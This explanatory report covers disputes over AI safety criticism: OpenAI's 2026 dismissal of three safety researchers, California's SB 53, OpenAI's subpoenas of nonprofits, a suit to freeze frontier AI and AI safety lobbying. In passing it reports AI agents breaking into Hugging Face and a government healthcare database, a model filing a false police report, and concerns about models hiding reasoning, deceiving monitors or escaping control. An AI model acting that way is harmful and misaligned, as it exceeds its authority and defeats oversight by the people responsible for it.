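The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories feared involved nothing illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. The lack of detail weakened their case, although the confidentiality agreements they objected to may partly explain it.

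In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements also forbade disparagement, and said that anyone who had signed one could reveal it and raise safety concerns. That October, it added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a 2025 paper on "chain of thought", the written reasoning many models produce before they answer. They argued that it gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it. Both later joined OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, they were worried about new designs that could let models reason for longer and write less of it down.

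*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni and some colleagues proposed that all companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt was working on the inquiry, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

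On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

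All three say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

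Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and never removed it, even though she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

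On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied leaking to The Information and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to accept embedded evaluators as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

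OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reported that OpenAI gave no direct answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

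### What outsiders can judge

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation and that some of them had used Signal for work conversations with an outsider. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that this was not its only reason for dismissing them. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information outside the company, whether their outside contacts were authorised, and whether their safety advocacy played a part.

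Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's findings and may never be able to read the messages that disappeared. They also don't know whether OpenAI has been more lenient with other employees who did the same things. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" that is common in Silicon Valley.

OpenAI has a fair reason not to discuss individual employees in public, but that doesn't explain why it would keep the details from the employees themselves. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

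But OpenAI had tolerated much public criticism from these researchers. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. All three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November the company made a new agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR had wanted.

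Mowshowitz found that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had objected to his sharing a safety document with outside researchers, and that he had also angered managers by taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz thinks giving Aschenbrenner a specific reason made OpenAI look worse, which might explain why it was vaguer in 2026.

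The dismissals can frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Suppose the employee with $2.5 million in unvested shares used to see a 1 per cent chance of losing their job for talking to an evaluator. If they now see a 10 per cent chance, their expected loss of shares has risen from $25,000 to $250,000. Wang said she feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported.

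OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three. They asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Its November agreement with Apollo Research only partly does this, because employees need approval to speak to Apollo in confidence.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the representatives asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal.

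The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

### Criticism that companies accepted

In July 2026, after the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing" according to her colleagues' letter, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading laboratories.

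Altman and Amodei both endorsed the idea of "pacing" in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. This made it company policy, at least in words. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the person credited with the term.

The letter was relatively easy for the companies to accept. It revealed no secrets, and it called for the government to slow every developer, so no company would fall behind its rivals by supporting it. A company would also find it hard to fire hundreds of signatories without severely damaging its own research. Balesni's proposal for models whose reasoning people can read also called for the whole industry to act together. But it concerned designs that OpenAI considered among its most valuable secrets, and only a few people were promoting it.

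### What California's law protects

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, has given some of these employees specific protection since January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing them for certain safety disclosures or using contracts or company rules to prevent those disclosures. The three would have to meet several conditions to rely on it.

The employer must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies.

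The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Balesni and Korbak probably qualify, because they worked on monitoring and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear whether Wang does, because a programme manager on a safety team may not be responsible for assessing such risks.

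The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. A warning that a particular model had already deceived its monitors would be stronger than a warning that future designs might be hard to monitor, which may be too general to count.

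To be protected under SB 53, an employee must also make the disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Balesni's discussions with a senior executive might qualify, and perhaps those with a board member. The list does not include outside evaluators or journalists, so neither Balesni's messages to Greenblatt nor Korbak's conversations with METR would qualify, even if they revealed a serious danger. The law therefore does not protect the conduct OpenAI reportedly cited when it dismissed the two men.

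Their best claim under SB 53 would therefore be that OpenAI punished them for warnings they gave inside the company. They would first have to show that protected warnings probably contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Claiming a "breach of trust" without details would not be enough, so a lawsuit could bring out evidence that is not public now.

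California's lawsuit against OpenAI is unlikely to do this. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the danger OpenAI's models posed to the public, and its title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior, but it also leaves out private evaluators.

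### Company whistleblowing policies

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally inform its directors and officers every quarter. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, but it does not have to publish its whistleblowing policy.

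OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, before SB 53 became law, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full policy. If companies published their policies, researchers could compare them before accepting a job, and evaluators would know which employees could speak to them without permission.

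## Subpoenas, lawsuits and public attacks between companies and advocacy groups

AI companies can make advocacy groups' work slower and more expensive, as OpenAI did with its subpoenas in 2025, even though they can't fire these critics as they could their own employees. A year later, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four other developers.

### What a subpoena demands of a bystander

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In American lawsuits, both sides collect evidence before trial, a stage called discovery, and either side may subpoena people and organisations that are not parties to the case. A lawyer can usually issue a subpoena without first asking a judge, so sending one takes little time or money.

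Answering a subpoena can be very expensive. The recipient has to search its emails, texts and files, and a lawyer has to check the results for confidential material before handing anything over. In a hypothetical case where the search finds 20,000 messages and a lawyer who charges $250 an hour reads 50 messages an hour, the review would take 400 hours and cost $100,000.

In federal court, a subpoena recipient that isn't a party to the case can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and keep the disputed documents unless the sender persuades a judge to order their release. The recipient can also ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge will consider whether the documents matter to the case, whether the sender could get them elsewhere, and whether the burden of producing them is out of proportion. A narrower subpoena might cover only certain years or people, and the judge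 can restrict who reads the documents or make the sender pay for the search. For advocacy groups, the constitutional right to free association can also protect donor lists and internal strategy. A small group may not know about these options until it finds a lawyer.

### The seven nonprofits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it was restructuring to give its commercial business more freedom. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competitor, sued to stop it. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the judge refused to block the change before trial but offered an early trial because she thought enough public interest was at stake. Musk had also led a $97.4 billion bid to buy OpenAI. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, and Malay Mail (2025) reported in August that the judge had ruled he must face them. The counterclaims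 gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for people who might be helping him.

OpenAI subpoenaed critics of its restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge, found that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

| Nonprofit | What it had done | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief in Musk's case and worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53 | All its funders, and documents on SB 53 and OpenAI's structure |
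| The Midas Project | Published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical 50-page report, with another group | All its funders, and documents on OpenAI's structure and investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | Documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501 |
| Ekō | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Documents on OpenAI's structure |
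| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the state to protect the nonprofit's assets | Ties to Musk and Meta, and anything on OpenAI's structure |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigned on the risks of advanced AI | A "quite broad" set of documents, by its own account |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the restructuring | Who funded it |

The San Francisco Foundation, a local grant-maker, is the least like a campaign group. It had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk.

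OpenAI's subpoena to Encode is the easiest to judge, because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published its nine requests for documents. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them. Five concerned links to Musk and his associates, and two of those also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Another concerned attempts to buy OpenAI. The remaining three, which did not depend on any link to Musk, were for the name of every funder with dates and amounts, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

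### What it cost them

Encode had three full-time employees. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a second subpoena, in his own name, when a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time. He called it the most stressful period of his working life. Calvin told The Verge that finding lawyers who worked for free saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Encode refused to hand over any documents.

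The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and an income of less than $75,000 in the previous year. The hypothetical legal bill above would have bankrupted it. Johnston found a lawyer, who told him he didn't have to produce everything. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field.

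The demands also put the groups' confidential sources at risk of exposure. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and full compliance would have revealed their identities to OpenAI. A former employee who heard of this might hesitate to talk to The Midas Project again, even though Johnston did not hand over all the documents.

### OpenAI's explanation and the replies

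Kwon wrote that Encode had been among the first outsiders to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon called subpoenas routine and said that lawyers normally start by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate. In a later post, he added that the other groups had also backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring and that some were newly formed.

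Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding and said their backers might own stakes worth billions in competitors. Some of the grounds for suspicion were thin. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but the couple who owned the house explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

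Encode said that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk paid him, he would have answered "man I wish". Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which made the suspicion less far-fetched in its case but doesn't show that he directed its work ten years later.

A public accusation of secret funding is hard for a small group to disprove, and OpenAI did not have to prove anything to raise the doubt. The group can clear itself only by naming its donors, some of whom may have given on condition of privacy.

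Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, posted that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). He agreed that Musk was trying to harm the company, but warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the affair to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had admitted and corrected its mistake in that dispute, but this time Kwon defended its actions.

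### Ordinary discovery or intimidation?

Michael Page, a former litigator who used to work at OpenAI, accepts that the company could seek evidence of harassment by Musk, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded. He thinks they were neither. Encode had filed only an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court on a point of law, and the brief included information about funding. Page found that Ekō, LASST and The Midas Project had not filed one. These groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page is not a neutral witness, because he had also campaigned against it and had worked with several of the groups.

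The breadth of the requests counts against OpenAI, though less than it might seem, because lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that such an approach might suit a fight between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" for nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

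The questions about legislation are harder to explain. To find out whether Musk was behind SB 53, OpenAI could have asked only for Encode's communications with him about the bill. Its request mentioned him but also covered everything else about SB 53, including Encode's private discussions with legislators. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. But a company that wanted to change the bill would still have found it useful to know how supporters were lobbying for it. The request to LASST about AB 501 is easier to defend, because that bill might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, the subject of Musk's lawsuit.

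The timing fits both explanations. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates Encode's subpoenas to early August, when California's legislature was still debating SB 53. The Midas Project's arrived on 19 August, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve OpenAI's restructuring. But in August, OpenAI was also gathering evidence for an early trial. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, after the governor signed SB 53, so that subpoena cannot have been an attempt to influence the bill.

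OpenAI never forced Encode to comply. Calvin says the company did not reply to Encode's written objection. Kwon says that the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, that most of OpenAI's questions went unanswered, and that discovery had closed. If OpenAI had badly needed the documents, it would normally have asked a judge to order their release, but sending the subpoena was enough to frighten or distract its critics if that was the goal.

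However, OpenAI may have given up because it expected to lose. In August a judge in the Musk case said the court was reconsidering its permission for part of OpenAI's discovery, after seeing how much the company was trying to "drive through this opening". Soon afterwards, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Several of OpenAI's requests to Encode covered the same topics, although the ruling was not about the nonprofits.

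OpenAI later won against Musk at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). It won without Encode's documents, so it evidently did not need them, though its lawyers could not have been sure of that in advance.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested the less sinister possibility that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. In 20 years of covering such cases, he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Carelessness would explain why the requests were so broad, but Kwon did not offer it as an excuse.

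The evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted to learn more than whether Musk was paying its critics, but it does not prove that anyone set out to frighten them. The subpoenas would look much the same from outside if lawyers had simply asked for everything in the hope of finding something useful. Messages between OpenAI's executives and their lawyers might settle the question, but legal privilege probably protects them. The motive made little difference to the recipients, and Page called the result a tax on criticism of OpenAI.

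### The suit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the Alliance for Secure AI, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, works for LASST, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's amended registration statement, filed the same week, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable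 to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The complaint then describes harm that it alleges has already happened: an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database, and one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Its opening examples all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case against the other three developers may have to rest more on what their models could do in future.

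California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unlawful or unfair. The nonprofits object to five, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
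- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with the public's health or property. Their hacking claim is probably the strongest because breaking into computers is already illegal, but the companies can reply that they never intended it. No law forbids companies from developing human-level AI, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that doing so is unfair or a nuisance.

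They must also show that they have a right to sue, which under this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter a threat to its mission. This explains the plaintiffs' claim, reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, that they took resources away from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI.

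The nonprofits want a court order rather than money. It would stop the five developers from building or releasing more capable systems, and stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). This is a lot to ask of a county court, and even a sympathetic judge might prefer to order better safeguards against the kinds of incident that have already happened. A complete freeze would also allow developers outside the case to catch up.

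Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer, and no court had ruled on the claims. OpenAI had already faced a similar demand from Florida's attorney general, who sued it in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, said the company was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That objection will be harder to make to the nonprofits' suit, which names five companies.

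Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. If the developers answer the nonprofits by pointing to their joint support for a slowdown, they may help the plaintiffs in that case.

The suit could also make companies less candid. If a chief executive's estimate of the danger can be used as evidence against the company, its lawyers will advise against publishing one. Outsiders, including the nonprofits, use such warnings to judge developers, and citing them in court may discourage new ones.

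If the case gets past the early challenges, both sides could demand documents. The plaintiffs could ask for internal safety records that no evaluator has seen. The companies would have better grounds for questioning these nonprofits than OpenAI had for questioning Encode, because the nonprofits chose to sue and their claim to have diverted resources makes their budgets and staff time relevant. The nonprofits could still object to naming their donors.

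### Whether pressure silenced the critics

None of the seven groups is known to have dropped its campaign because of the subpoenas, though Encode kept quiet about the details of its subpoena for about two months. Calvin told Goldman that he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from SB 53, and he published his account after the governor signed the bill. His posts spread widely and brought Encode, which had three people, national press coverage and support from former OpenAI employees and Achiam.

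Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained to The Verge that people were now discussing subpoenas instead of what would happen to the nonprofit's assets. Later that month, the two attorneys general approved the restructuring, with some conditions on oversight. The subpoenas took up the critics' time in the last weeks before the decision, though they may have had nothing to do with it.

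The wider campaign continued. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that includes the San Francisco Foundation, had more than 60 member organisations and planned to step up its advocacy. LASST's part in the November suit is further evidence that the subpoenas did not deter it from confronting developers. But the security breaches of summer 2026 would have given campaigners a reason to sue even if OpenAI had sent no subpoenas.

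Donations would be another measure of the effect, but charities' tax returns appear many months late, and money for AI safety was growing anyway, as METR's $71 million in new commitments shows. A rise in Encode's income after October 2025 could reflect sympathy over the subpoena, the group's success with SB 53, or the general growth in funding.

OpenAI also funded some of its critics. In December 2025 its foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits. One of them, PICO California, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and was due to receive $450,000. That is more than six times The Midas Project's income in the year before it was subpoenaed. PICO's director said the grant placed no unusual limits on advocacy and that the group would stay active in the coalition. On that account, OpenAI was accommodating a critic, though PICO may find it harder to criticise the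 foundation if it hopes for another grant.

The groups that spoke publicly were probably the least afraid. Many nonprofit leaders would talk only anonymously, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of an October 2025 TechCrunch report. Nobody can count the small organisations that decided not to sign a letter or publish a report because they could not afford a lawyer.

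The pressure seems to have backfired with the best-known groups because publicity brought them free lawyers and new allies, an outcome that the earlier model of voluntary safety measures allows for. It may have worked better on groups that received little public attention. The Midas Project fits partly in both categories. It became much better known, but if it cannot get insurance, a single libel suit could ruin it, and Johnston has to consider that risk each time he publishes something about a large company.

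## Lobbying and election spending over AI safety bills

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode while the group was campaigning for SB 53, a bill it had helped write. Companies can also lobby legislators to reject, amend or pass such a bill.

A company that opposes a bill gains most if the bill dies, because it then has no new duties. But legislators have little reason to listen to a company that will oppose the bill whatever they change. Take a hypothetical bill that would cost a company 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of becoming law. If the company's opposition cuts that chance to 40 per cent, its expected cost is 40. If it instead supports the bill in return for amendments that reduce the cost to 30, and its support raises the chance to 80 per cent, its expected cost is only 24.

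The bill's sponsors may gain from this deal too. If passing the original bill is worth 100 to them and passing the amended one is worth 60, they can expect 48 from the deal and 40 from a fight. But if the company would have kept quiet without a deal, they should refuse, because they could then expect 50 from the original bill.

A company gives up the least by supporting an AI safety bill when it already does most of what the bill requires. It may even benefit, since its rivals would have to do the same.

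### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, with Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. A new state agency would have overseen the developers, and the attorney general could have sued a negligent developer before any disaster happened.

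In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators offering to support the bill if they amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies liable after a catastrophe, judging them partly by the quality of their safety plans, rather than enforce standards in advance. It also asked legislators to drop the new agency.

The August amendments made most of these changes. They dropped the agency and removed the attorney general's power to sue for negligence before a catastrophe, though he could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener called the changes he had accepted very reasonable and said they met the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he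 was not certain.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. In a letter signed by Jason Kwon, the company argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, and that leaving California would not exempt a company that still did business there. Google and Meta also objected. Meta mainly worried that developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, would be held responsible for what other people did with those models. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

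Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His stated reason was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill included that size threshold to protect start-ups. Anthropic had won most of the amendments it sought, but the bill did not become law. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted without negotiating over the text. Nobody outside the governor's office can tell how much the companies' letters influenced him.

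### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a disclosure bill that followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had set up. He left out SB 1047's liability rules and shutdown requirement from the start. The July version of SB 53 would still have required independent audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed that clause in early September. Technology companies had fought similar clauses in other bills, but it is unclear which companies, if any, secured the change.

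In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, days after its audit requirement was removed. It said it preferred national rules but could not wait for them, and that without a law, competition might lead developers to disclose less. Anthropic already published most of what the bill required. Meta and xAI had produced their safety frameworks late and under pressure from governments, so the law was more likely to constrain them than it was to constrain Anthropic.

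Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month. Adam Billen of Encode, which had settled for a law that stopped companies from getting worse, told TechCrunch that companies already did most of what the law required. He said it mattered because some had begun to skimp.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

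Anthropic did not endorse this bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the text was too broad and that large fines for minor, technical breaches could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that the bill did not apply to small companies.

After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul asked for a rewrite that followed SB 53 closely. She signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would make her changes in the next session. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and gained a new state office to enforce the law. Gounardes claimed victory over companies that, he said, had tried to kill the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

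The companies' critics won two laws in three attempts, but in each case legislators gave up a way of checking or stopping a developer before its model does harm.

### One national law

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, would let companies deal with one legislature instead of fifty. It could make the rules stricter or weaker, depending on what Congress replaces the state laws with.

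In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and put almost nothing in place of state rules. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, which angered White House officials. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

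OpenAI took longer to accept state laws. It had wanted Congress to set the rules, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, and had lobbied against some of the California bills it endorsed on 9 September 2026. The same day it called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. OpenAI said a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind about the California bills, and that it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

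The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, disclosed that summer, had also made a law more likely. Under Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, a company in this position has good reason to stop resisting and help write the rules. But Stan (2026) noted in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist described its work in the states as "reverse federalism" while its president was helping to fund a campaign group that wanted Congress to override the states.

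### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill of its own. Under the bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their most capable models, publish the findings and undergo review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. They could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other federal agency could halt it.

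Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

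Many safety advocates were furious. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law, because it would take away state courts' power to suspend a model and give federal courts a power they could hardly ever use. Bores pointed out that in June Anthropic had opposed pre-emption unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and he found the draft weaker than those proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He credited Anthropic with going further than other developers and liked its terms on evaluators' access, but he preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. He also warned that without a licensing system, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest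 and least demanding audits.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not limit state or federal regulation. The draft went beyond earlier proposals by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He also said the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came straight from California law.

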